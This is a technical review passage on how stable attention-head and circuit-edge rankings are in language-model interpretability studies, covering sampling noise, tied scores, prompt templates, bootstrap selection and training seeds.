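Agreement about layers may still be useful, since someone might save time by searching only the middle of a model. But it doesn't support a claim about particular heads. Reporting the overlap next to both chance levels separates agreement about layers from agreement about heads.

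### How noise reorders heads

Even if a model's heads differ in a lasting way, we only ever see noisy estimates of their scores. A probe with a true accuracy of 80%, tested on 82 independent questions, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{82}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. If one head's probe is truly two points better than another's, and their errors are independent, the worse head will come out ahead in about 37% of samples. With a true difference of one point, it will do so in about 44%, which is close to a coin flip.

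The figure of 82 matches the number of validation questions in the ITI setup, but two features of those data change the calculation. One is that the questions have several answers each. Li and colleagues report an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. The standard error would be only 1.6 points if the 600 or so question-answer pairs were independent, and the full 4.4 if the probe were always right or always wrong on every answer to a question. For a correlation of $c$ between the errors on answers to the same question, and $m$ answers per question, the effective number of pairs is

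$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{82\,m}{1+(m-1)c}$$

With $m = 7.3$ and $c = 0.2$, this gives about 265 pairs and a standard error of 2.5 points.

Testing all the heads on the same questions makes the ranking more stable, because many probes will tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Errors that every head shares move all the scores together and leave the order unchanged. If the two heads' errors in the two-point example had a correlation of 0.7, the worse head would score higher in 28% of samples instead of 37%.

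Researchers can account for these correlations without estimating them separately if they resample questions, keeping each question's answers together, and rescore every head on the same resampled questions. Refitting the probes each time also captures the noise from the training data. Nogueira and colleagues describe the usual procedure for feature selection, which is to take many bootstrap samples, run the whole selection on each, and measure how much the chosen sets vary.

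Selection should be more stable when each score uses more data, and Kuncheva found this on a spam-detection dataset of e-mails with 57 features. She ran a feature-selection procedure ten times, estimating the quality of each candidate set by averaging over 10 random splits of the training data, then repeated the experiment with 100 splits. The ten runs agreed more closely with 100 splits.

Noise does more damage at the top of a ranking than across the whole. Write a head's score as its true value plus an independent error. The expected correlation between two independent measurements of the same heads is then the reliability

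$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the spread of true values between heads and $\sigma_E$ is the standard error. With a standard error of 4.4 points, a true spread of 8 points across the model gives a reliability of 0.77. Among a group of strong heads whose true values have a spread of only 2 points, it is 0.17. A ranking can therefore look stable overall while the order of its best heads is mostly noise.

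### Why the top scores are too high

Erramilli tested selected heads on new prompts because a head can score well by luck, and this luck can raise the top scores considerably. Suppose 50 heads all have a true probe accuracy of 75%. If they were tested on 82 independent questions and their errors were independent of each other, the best head would score about 86% on average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the best head would still score about 81%. In both cases, its expected accuracy on new questions would be 75%.

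The 83.3% accuracy of ITI's best head in LLaMA-7B has this bias because it is the highest of 1,024 scores. Li and colleagues also trained one probe on the outputs of all the heads together, which reached 84.4%. That score was not selected in this way, so the true gap between the two may be larger than 1.1 points.

This bias exaggerates the gap between the selected heads and the rest without changing the order of heads in a given sample, so researchers might expect the selection to be more stable than it is. Rescoring the heads on held-out questions shows how much of the gap was due to chance.

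### Tied scores

Accuracy on 82 questions can take only 83 values, so in a model with 1,024 heads, many heads must have tied scores. Ties matter most at the cutoff. If 14 heads are clearly in the top 16 and six more are tied for the last two places, the score does not determine which two to take.

When heads have equal scores, software often orders them by their position in the list, which can put the same heads first in every ranking. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that breaking ties by a fixed identifier inflates the similarity between rankings of search results, while breaking them at random adds noise. The paper's solution is to treat a tie as uncertainty about the order and average the similarity over every way of breaking it.

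In the example above, each of the six tied heads would get a place in a third of the possible orders. If the same six are tied in both rankings, they contribute

$$6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

of a shared head on average. Sorting by position would count two.

The correlations also need adjusting for ties. For Spearman, tied heads each receive the average of the ranks they occupy, and the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks replaces the formula above. For Kendall, tau-b reduces the denominator to account for tied pairs.

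### The ceiling on agreement between tasks

Researchers often compare the rankings for two different tasks and conclude from a low correlation that the tasks use different heads. But noise alone can make the correlation low. If the errors in the two rankings are independent,

$$\rho_{\mathrm{observed}} \approx \rho_{\mathrm{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of the rankings within each task. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations between scores and only approximate for ranks. With a reliability of 0.4 on both tasks, even two tasks that used exactly the same heads would show a correlation of about 0.4.

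A high correlation between tasks is easier to interpret than a low one, which can't be interpreted until someone has measured how reliable the rankings are within each task. Shi and colleagues found correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 for gradient rankings. Unreliable rankings couldn't correlate that highly unless the tasks shared some source of error.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this missing number matters. Bansal and colleagues scored the 4,608 attention heads of OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters, using the same kind of gradient score as Michel and colleagues. They scored the heads on 14 language tasks, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt, and computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of tasks.

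All the correlations were positive and significant at the 1% level, but with this many heads, even a correlation of 0.04 would be significant if the heads were independent. The important heads also clustered in the middle layers on every task, which would produce positive correlations without any agreement about individual heads. Bansal and colleagues found that each task's ranking correlated with the ranking averaged over all 14 tasks, but that average includes the task itself.

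The lowest correlations involved ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task with long passages. With no examples in the prompt, its head ranking had a correlation of only 0.13 with the rankings for COPA and Winogrande, two tests of commonsense reasoning. Yet of the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, 71% were also in the top 30% for COPA and 76% were in the top 30% for Winogrande, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the heads important for ReCoRD are also important for the other two tasks, even though the rankings differ.

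These figures are hard to reconcile. If the order were random within the top 30% and within the rest, overlaps of this size would produce correlations of about 0.37 and 0.41. For the correlation to be as low as 0.13, the heads within each group would have to appear in largely opposite orders on the two tasks, and there is no obvious reason for that. One of the figures may not quite match its description.

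Pruning gave a more direct test. When Bansal and colleagues removed the half of the heads that ranked lowest on ReCoRD, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande hardly changed. When they removed 70%, it fell sharply, so the heads the tasks did not share seem to have mattered. At 70%, accuracy on ReCoRD itself was higher with the average ranking than with ReCoRD's own. The ReCoRD ranking may have been noisy, and averaging over 14 tasks may have removed some of the noise, though the paper does not test that explanation.

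The study's closest approximation to a reliability measure is the correlation between rankings for the same task with different numbers of examples in the prompt. Averaged over the 14 tasks, this correlation was 0.39 between zero and one example, 0.37 between zero and five, and 0.41 between one and five. If the rankings had a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation of 0.13 between ReCoRD and COPA would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.33, compared with about 0.14 if the reliability were 0.95.

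But the 0.4 correlation depends on more than reliability. Adding examples changes what the model has to do, which would lower the correlation, while scoring heads on the same test questions each time would raise it. Bansal and colleagues did not repeat the ranking on new questions with the same task and number of examples, so we can't use their results to separate differences between tasks from noise in the scores.

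## Whether rankings survive new data and new prompt templates

Researchers can measure how stable a ranking is by keeping the model and task fixed, changing the prompts, and ranking the heads again. They can draw a new sample from the same source, so that only details such as names and numbers differ. They can also paraphrase the existing prompts, or use a template with a different structure, where the word that determines the answer may appear elsewhere in the sentence.

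*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) tested new samples and paraphrases, but it ranked circuit edges rather than attention heads. A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for some behaviour, and an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 possible edges.

### Repeating the search on new prompts

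Méloux and colleagues scored edges with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). The method uses pairs of prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one, changed slightly so that the correct answer is different. An edge's score estimates how much the model's output would change if that edge alone carried its value from the corrupted prompt. The researchers averaged the scores over all prompts and took the 30 edges with the largest absolute averages, then added more until the selected edges connected the model's input to its output.

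They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the latter on three tasks:

- **Names:** Lisa and Sara go somewhere, Lisa gives a drink to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Sara".
- **Years:** an event lasts from the year 1142 to the year 11–, and the model should choose two digits greater than 42.
- **Verbs:** after "The worker" or "The workers", the model should choose a verb that agrees with the noun.

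The search was repeated on bootstrap samples of one dataset, on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the edges of two circuits found under the same kind of change.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
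| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verbs | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verbs | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The paper's headline figures, 0.561 for bootstrapping and 0.799 for paraphrasing, are the bottom-row averages across models and tasks. They cover different cases, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb prompts. On the five cases that all three columns share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Two sets of equal size share 60% of their members when their overlap is 0.43, and 89% when it is 0.80. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on verbs is uninformative because that circuit had only one edge.

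Méloux and colleagues conclude from the bootstrap results that a circuit found on one dataset may be an artefact of the sample. But bootstrapping changed the circuits much more than generating new data did. This is odd because, in theory, the average score in a bootstrap sample varies about as much as in a fresh sample of the same size.

On the names task, circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full Llama-3.2-1B on 66% of prompts, while circuits from new datasets disagreed on only 15%. Resampling alone should not make circuits that much worse, so the two conditions probably used different prompts or different numbers of them. Méloux and colleagues used both a fixed dataset from earlier research and a program that generates new prompts. Circuits from paraphrased prompts disagreed with the model on 16% of prompts, close to the figure for new datasets, so the new datasets are the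 better baseline for judging paraphrase. Compared with that baseline, paraphrasing did not reduce stability on average.

When circuits are small, changing even one edge also shifts the overlap considerably. With the original data and standard settings, the circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had 7 edges for names, 16 for years and 25 for verbs. Replacing one of the seven edges in the names circuit lowers the Jaccard overlap to 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 0.56.

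### How differences between prompts change the selected set

To find the source of the instability, Méloux and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt, using both exact ablation and a gradient-based approximation of it. For each edge they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores divided by the absolute value of their mean. The scores varied considerably between prompts even with exact ablation, so part of the variation comes from real differences in how the model handles them. The coefficient of variation was consistently higher with the gradient approximation, so the approximation adds noise of its own.

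Averaging over n prompts reduces this variation only by a factor of √n. Suppose two heads have true average scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and each head's score has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts. If their errors are independent, the weaker head ranks higher in 41% of samples of 100 prompts, 23% of samples of 1,000, and 1% of samples of 10,000. When many heads have similar scores near the cutoff, one ranking can contain several such reversals.

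EAP-IG averages scores before taking the absolute value, so an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others gets an average near zero with a large relative error. Michel and colleagues' head score avoids this cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging.

### Conductance and integrated gradients

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to reduce the noise by changing the score. Both their method and EAP-IG move the model's input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $T$ small steps. At each step $t$, they measure the gradient of the output measure $M$ with respect to an activation $a$, one of the numbers that an edge carries. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change:

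$$I_{\mathrm{IG}} = (a^T - a^0)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_t$$

Conductance multiplies each gradient by the activation's change during that step:

$$I_{\mathrm{cond}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_t\,(a^{t+1} - a^t)$$

Conductance and integrated gradients agree if the activation changes at a steady rate. They differ when an activation changes mostly while the output is insensitive to it. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the output is the sum of two branches. The activation in one branch rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3 again, but the output doesn't depend on it during the middle stretch. This branch therefore changes the output by 2/3, while the other changes it by 1. Conductance gives these values. Integrated gradients spreads the activation's change evenly over the three stretches and scores the branches 10/9 and 1,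 which puts them in the wrong order.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of this kind. The proof concerns accuracy, which differs from repeatability because a biased score can give the same wrong order on every sample. Their evidence on repeatability comes from an experiment in which they built a dataset of roughly 10,000 prompts for each task, drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement, and found a circuit on each, treating each template separately. They then computed the Jaccard overlap of all six pairs of circuits.

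They repeated this with two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, on the same three kinds of task that Méloux and colleagues used. Circuits chosen by conductance overlapped at least as much as those chosen by integrated gradients, and often more. The conductance circuits were not consistently better at reproducing the full model's behaviour. Some of the instability under resampling therefore comes from the scoring method, and researchers can remove that part without collecting more data.

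The formulas would work equally well with a head's output in place of an edge's activation. A gradient score for heads, such as Michel and colleagues', uses the gradient at a single input, so it ignores how the gradient changes as the input changes. Conductance might also make head rankings more stable, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on edges.

### Changing the template

Wu and colleagues then identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates. For verb agreement, they used 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups that corresponded to two sets of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

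One prompt begins "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the next verb should be plural, and another is "The teachers the parent", where it should be singular. Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126, or about 164 shared edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 17, so the circuits were different but related.

Wu and colleagues ran each prompt through the other one's circuit, which means that they held all edges outside that circuit at their values from the corrupted prompt. They measured the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one:

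| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like…" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit for the senators prompt led the model to favour the wrong verb form on the teachers prompt. Using the teachers circuit on the senators prompt did much less harm, despite the same small overlap between the circuits.

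Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on the other tasks, though the separation was not always so sharp. In a set of small models trained on computer code, circuits for prompts from different templates had an average overlap of 0.21 to 0.38 on a task about closing quotation marks and 0.32 to 0.45 on a task about "else" and "elif" statements. Each circuit contained about 5% of the edges, so random circuits would overlap by less than 0.03. Some of these models had been trained with most of their weights at zero, in the hope of simpler circuits, but they too used different circuits for different templates.

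Wu and colleagues argue from these results that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can list every template that might express the task. They add that steering a model through a task circuit is therefore not guaranteed to work on unseen templates.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a less extreme test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and used EAP-IG to find one circuit per variant from 600 prompts. They checked whether each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on another variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. Across three models, 43 of 136 pairs of variants passed in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

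Circuits overlapped less when the prompt changed more. In one of the tasks, the prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, and the model must say what is in a certain box. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, but the circuits for the first and eighth positions overlapped by only 0.41. The circuit for the first position reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour at that position and 27% at the eighth.

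### Why paraphrasing looks harmless and templates do not

The overlaps in these experiments range from almost zero to almost 0.9, but the researchers varied different things.

| Researchers | What they changed | Scores averaged over | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Wording, by paraphrase | A dataset | 0.64–0.89 |
| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity or subject | 600 prompts | Medians of 0.45–0.55 |
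| Wu and colleagues | Template, code tasks | One prompt | Averages of 0.21–0.45 |
| Wu and colleagues | Template, verb agreement | One prompt | Almost 0 between groups |

The contrast most likely arises because a new template can change what the model has to compute, while a paraphrase usually doesn't. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb must agree with the word just before it, but in the sentence about the senators, it must agree with a noun seven words back. A model could reasonably use different heads to find those two nouns. The paraphrase experiment also left out verb agreement, the task on which circuits from different templates were almost disjoint. In their other tests on that task, Méloux and colleagues used only the pattern "The" plus a noun.

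Averaging also explains some of the difference. If a paraphrased dataset contains a similar mixture of sentence structures to the original, its average scores will hardly change, even if the model uses a different circuit for each structure. Scores from a single prompt aren't averaged, so the resulting circuits are noisier. But noise can't be the main reason for the two groups in GPT-2 small, because single-prompt circuits within each group agreed well.

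Circuit size may also matter. The circuits of Méloux and colleagues had at most a few dozen edges under standard settings, while those for GPT-2 small on verb agreement in the template experiment had over 700. The model may use the strongest edges for any prompt, and the differences between templates may appear further down the ranking. Running the paraphrase experiment on the verb templates, with averaged scores and a fixed number of edges, would separate these explanations.

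Rai and colleagues' results are probably the best guide so far to what happens when researchers average over many prompts and change the prompts' structure. They found moderate overlap between variants, and the circuits usually transferred in at least one direction. On arithmetic and completing repeated sequences, no pair of variants failed in both directions. The claim that templates are decisive therefore holds for some tasks but not others.

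### From edges to heads

Edge rankings are likely to look less stable than head rankings, because edges can change while heads stay the same. If two circuits contain the same ten heads but connect them differently, their edge overlap could be 0 while their head overlap is 1. The heads can't change while the edges stay the same, because a circuit that loses a head also loses all of that head's edges.

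Méloux and colleagues' list of the most common edges in GPT-2 small illustrates the difference. They built 330 circuits, varying the data, scoring method and settings together. Three edges leaving the same head in layer 8 appeared in 52%, 50% and 50% of the circuits. The head was therefore in at least 52% of the circuits, and possibly in all of them, depending on how often the three edges occurred together.

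Circuits also have a source of instability that lists of heads don't. Unlike a top-K set, a circuit must connect the input to the output, so losing one edge can remove a whole path. But noisy averages near a cutoff are the same problem for heads as for edges.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a case where heads stay in use while their inputs change. On the names task, circuits for single prompts clustered by prompt structure, and heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. Across languages, the model reused components, but the signals were often specific to one language. This would help a ranking of heads stay stable across templates, but an intervention might transfer less well, because a vector computed from one template might not suit the signals that the same head receives in another.

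Li and Subramani (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They ranked components (whole attention heads and MLP blocks) on 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks in five models, and kept the top-scoring 10% for each prompt. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of its prompts. The median share of a single prompt's selected components that belonged to the task's circuit was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with another scoring method. When they ranked individual MLP neurons instead, the median with EAP-IG was only 3.9%, which fits the idea that coarser units give more stable rankings.

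These figures mix heads with MLP blocks, and the MLP blocks account for much of the agreement. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so its top 10% contains 23 components. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up over 93% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits. Any two sets of 23 from the same 26 blocks must share at least 20, so the high agreement there is almost no evidence about the stability of head rankings.

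Llama-3.2-3B is more informative because it has 672 heads and only 28 MLP blocks, so at least 42 of the 70 components in its top 10% must be heads. If reuse in this model was close to the overall median of 88.6%, about 62 of the 70 components belonged to the task's circuit. Even if those 62 included all 28 MLP blocks, the other 34 were heads, which is 81% of the 42 heads in the top 10%. This rough estimate suggests that a good share of the top heads recur from one prompt to the next. Rankings averaged over hundreds of prompts should agree even better.

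However, a ranking can agree closely across prompts without being specific to the task, because components that score highly on every task will make any ranking look stable. Li and Subramani found that the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56.

Changing the format of the prompt seems to affect heads more. Bansal and colleagues found correlations of about 0.4 between head rankings that differed only in the number of solved examples in the prompt. This is a bigger change to the template than new wording, but it tests the rankings directly. Huang's result for new data in an unchanged template is more encouraging, since the five heads chosen on 100 copying prompts still had a large effect on 100 others. This shows that the selected heads remained important, but not that a second ranking would have picked the same five.

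None of these experiments used probe accuracy, which is the criterion ITI uses. Probe rankings could behave differently because each score depends on a classifier that has to be refitted on every sample, and because a probe may pick up on wording that happens to go with true answers in one template. Every ITI run already produces two top-48 sets from different halves of TruthfulQA, so counting the heads they share would test stability on new data without further model runs. Testing stability across templates would take a little more work, because it requires recording the heads' outputs again with the same questions and answers in a different format.

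### More prompts, more templates

Collecting more prompts reduces sampling noise, but it can't make up for a lack of templates. Suppose that a head's true score varies between templates with standard deviation $\sigma_B$, and between prompts in the same template with standard deviation $\sigma_W$. If we average over $N$ prompts spread evenly over $g$ randomly chosen templates, the variance of the head's average score is

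$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{g} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{N}$$

Adding prompts to the same template shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma_B = 1$ and $\sigma_W = 2$, the standard error is 1.00 for 1,000 prompts in one template, and still 1.00 for 10,000. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts evenly over ten templates lowers the standard error to 0.32.

A ranking from one template can look very stable when researchers bootstrap the prompts and still fail to hold for new wording, because every bootstrap sample uses the same template. If the data contain several templates, researchers can instead resample whole templates, each with all its prompts.

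But averaging over templates can also hide that the model uses different components for each. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and the task about boxes, in equal numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each task's circuit failed on the other task. The circuit from the mixture worked on both, and 98% of its edges were in at least one of the separate circuits. Its performance alone did not show that it was mostly a combination of two mechanisms.

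That combination had room for both mechanisms because it contained 5% of all the model's edges, but a top-K set of 16 heads has less room. If two templates rely on entirely different heads, a set based on the average can include at most 16 of the 32 heads that separate rankings would select. Averaging also favours heads with moderate scores on every template over heads that score highly on only one. A head that scores 0.6 on both templates ranks above one that scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. This may suit an intervention that has to work on any prompt, but it makes the ranking a poor description of how the model handles either template.

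Rai and colleagues suggest clustering prompts by the pattern of their edge scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each cluster. This doesn't require knowing which template a prompt came from. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test whether the circuits behave differently. The same could be done with head scores, although anyone steering a model this way would also need a rule for choosing which heads to use on a new prompt.

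### Selecting heads by how often they recur

Another remedy is to repeat the ranking on many bootstrap samples and keep only the heads that reach the top K in most of them. In the 330 circuits from GPT-2 small, 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared at least once, but only 94 appeared in 30% of the circuits or more, and fewer than ten appeared in over 80%. Unlike a single top-K list, these frequencies show which parts of a result depend on one particular sample or setting.

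If the errors in a head's score are roughly normal and the cutoff score is fixed, keeping heads that are selected in at least half of the bootstrap samples gives nearly the same set as ranking once on the original data. Raising the threshold to 90% requires a head's score to be at least about 1.3 standard errors above the cutoff. The table shows how the threshold changes a head's chance of selection.

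| Head's true score | Chance with a single ranking | Chance with a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At the cutoff | 50% | 10% |
| One standard error above | 84% | 39% |
| Two standard errors above | 98% | 76% |

The strict threshold keeps out most borderline heads, so researchers can be more confident in those that remain, but selection is still unstable near the threshold. A head one standard error above the old cutoff was fairly likely to be selected before, and now its chance is closer to 50%. The selected set will be more stable only if fewer heads lie near the new cutoff than near the old one, which is plausible because high scores are usually rarer than middling ones. The set will also be smaller, and filling it up to K heads means readmitting less certain ones.

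Li and Subramani's rule is similar, but it counts single prompts instead of bootstrap samples. When they raised the threshold from half of the prompts to 85%, the average share of a prompt's EAP-IG components that belonged to the task's circuit fell to 61%. It fell to 39% when they required all of the prompts. If 60% of the prompts use one template and 40% another, a head that matters only for the less common template can never reach a threshold of 50%, however large its effect. Averaging its scores over all the prompts could still select it. Researchers can compute frequencies within each template and keep the heads that pass the threshold in most templates, so that the more common template doesn't decide the outcome.

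Whichever remedy they choose, researchers can check it by leaving one template out. They rank the heads on all the other templates, rank them again on the one left out, and count the heads that appear in both top-K sets. To estimate how much disagreement comes from sampling noise alone, they can compare the top-K sets from two separate samples of a single template, each as large as the samples in the main comparison. If the overlap across templates is lower than the overlap within one template, the further drop is due to the new wording.

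## Whether rankings survive new seeds and training runs

Testing a ranking on new prompts leaves the model unchanged, but changing the seed may not. Depending on the study, the seed may set the order of the prompts, the initial values of a probe, or the random weights from which pretraining began. A claim that a ranking is stable across five seeds therefore means little unless we know what the seeds changed.

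### What a seed can change

| What the seed changes | What stays the same | Do head numbers correspond? |
|---|---|---|
| The sampling of prompts or the fitting of the score | The whole model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The pretrained starting weights | Yes, approximately |
| Pretraining | The architecture and training text | No |

When researchers repeat only the scoring, head 5 in layer 10 is the same head every time. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the runs all start from the same pretrained model and usually stay fairly close to it, so a head's number still refers to recognizably the same head.

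Pretraining from scratch removes this link. A layer adds $\sum_h W_h z_h$ to the running vector, and the order of the terms doesn't matter, so swapping heads 3 and 7 along with all their weights wouldn't change the model's outputs. A layer with 12 heads has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent orderings, and random starting weights favour none of them. A head that finds repeated names could be number 3 in one run and number 7 in the next.

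Comparing head numbers across pretraining runs can therefore show whether a criterion favors the same layers, but not whether it selects the same heads. Suppose that two models with 12 layers of 12 heads learn the same heads in each layer but in a different random order, and a criterion selects the same three heads per layer in both. On average, only 9 of the 36 selected heads would have the same layer and head numbers in both models, no more than if the heads had been selected at random. To compare the heads themselves, researchers first have to match each head in one model with its counterpart in the other.

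### Repeating the search on one model

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ran a search for important heads with five seeds on Pythia-410M, a pretrained model with 384 heads, without changing its weights. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, a mixture of Bs and Cs, and ends by asking for one of two words, such as "various" or "successful". The researchers measured how far the model's preference between the words shifts when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. They then searched for up to 12 heads that account for the shift, both when the heads are ablated and when they are given their average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs.

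In three versions of the experiment, a fixed rule sets the order of the symbols: all Bs first, all Cs first, or alternating. Every seed therefore gave the same prompts and, as expected, the same heads. The researchers point out that this agreement doesn't test stability on new prompts.

In the remaining version, the seed shuffles the symbols. The selected sets had about seven heads each, and the lowest Jaccard overlap among the three seeds with documented sets was 5/9 (0.556), which is the overlap between two sets of seven that share five heads. Two random sets of seven from the whole model would share 0.13 heads on average, and two drawn from the same shortlist of 48, the number that reached the final stage of the search, would share about one. The agreement is therefore well above chance and shows that the selection is stable when the prompts are reshuffled, but it doesn't show whether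 the selection would be stable if the model were retrained.

Across the five seeds, the selected heads varied more than the effect of ablating them. Ablating them removed 87% of the shift on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers removed 7%. Changing the ordering rule altered the selection much more than changing the seed did. One head was enough when all the Bs came first, but the search used all 12 when all the Cs came first.

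When a search involves training, its results can also depend on the search's random seed. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested this on transformers they had trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Their search learns which small components, such as single MLP neurons, it can remove with little effect on the model's predictions. They ran it twice on the same model with different search seeds, grouped the connections between the remaining components by layer and type, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups from each run. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80.

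These are groups of circuit edges rather than heads, and their overlap is weaker evidence of repeatability than it looks. In a model with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, random sets of groups overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, which suggests there were only about a dozen groups to choose from. In the dense model, they overlapped by about 0.60. The order of the groups was better evidence, since rank-biased overlap was 0.86 to 0.88 in the two models, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings.

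The fitting seed will matter more for some criteria than for others. A regularized linear probe like ITI's has a single best fit to a given set of examples, so different starting values should give nearly the same score. LoFiT's scaling factors are not guaranteed to have a single best fit, so their scores could vary more with the seed. This effect could be isolated by refitting the factors with several seeds on the same examples and counting the heads that the top-K sets share.

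### Fine-tuning BERT with five seeds

Fine-tuning seeds can change the selected heads considerably. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) showed this in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, using BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They added a small classifier to BERT and fine-tuned the whole model for each of the nine tasks in GLUE, a benchmark that covers abilities such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each task, they used five seeds to set the classifier's starting weights. The pretrained weights were the same in every run.

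They then pruned each fine-tuned model in steps:

1. Score every head and MLP block with the gradient score of Michel and colleagues.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and the lowest-scoring MLP block.
3. Repeat for as long as the model keeps at least 90% of its original performance, then continue with heads alone and finally with MLP blocks alone.

Agreement between runs on which heads survived, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across tasks, where 0 is chance agreement. If each run kept half of its heads, two runs would share 58% to 66% of their surviving heads, compared with 50% by chance.

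Prasanna and colleagues explain this by the distribution of the scores. At any step, most heads have low scores and the procedure could remove any of them with about equal success, so small differences between runs decide which ones go. An intervention might also work about equally well on any of these heads, so low agreement does not by itself show that the selection is useless.

The pruning procedure probably makes the instability worse. Each removal changes the scores of the remaining components, so small initial differences between two runs can grow. Heads and MLP blocks also interact, because a model with fewer MLP blocks relies more on its heads. A kappa of 0.15 to 0.32 therefore describes agreement between runs of the whole procedure, and ranking the heads just once in each fine-tuned model might give better agreement.

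Prasanna and colleagues also tested whether the surviving components were better than others. They restored each pruned model to its pretrained weights, fine-tuned it again, and compared it with random subnetworks of the same size. The random subnetworks mostly performed on par with the selected ones, even though the selected ones were chosen and tested on the same data, which should have favoured them. The subnetworks mostly contained over half of the model, so each random one must have shared many components with the selected one. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that these shared components were enough.

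The scores still carried some information. Subnetworks built mainly from the discarded components averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks after fine-tuning, about the same as older non-transformer models. Random subnetworks were also less reliable than selected ones, with a standard deviation of over 10 points on several tasks, though fine-tuning them again reduced this on the larger datasets.

Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned each selected subnetwork again with the seed that had produced it, so they attribute the subnetworks' reliability to their fit with that seed's classifier. Fine-tuning each subnetwork with a different seed's classifier would show how much of its advantage depends on that fit.

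A smaller group of components survived under all five seeds. For most tasks, this group contained only about 10% to 26% of the model's weights, yet using it alone lowered performance by about 10 points on average. If five independent selections each kept 60% of the components, 8% would survive all five by chance, or 17% if each kept 70%. The group that survived all five seeds is probably larger than chance would produce, but how much larger depends on how much each run kept.

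This group suggests that rankings are unstable mostly in the middle, where many heads have similar scores. Pruning half of a model puts the cutoff among those heads. An intervention on 16 heads puts it much higher, where the scores may be further apart. The kappa values from BERT are therefore a poor guide to the stability of small top-K sets.

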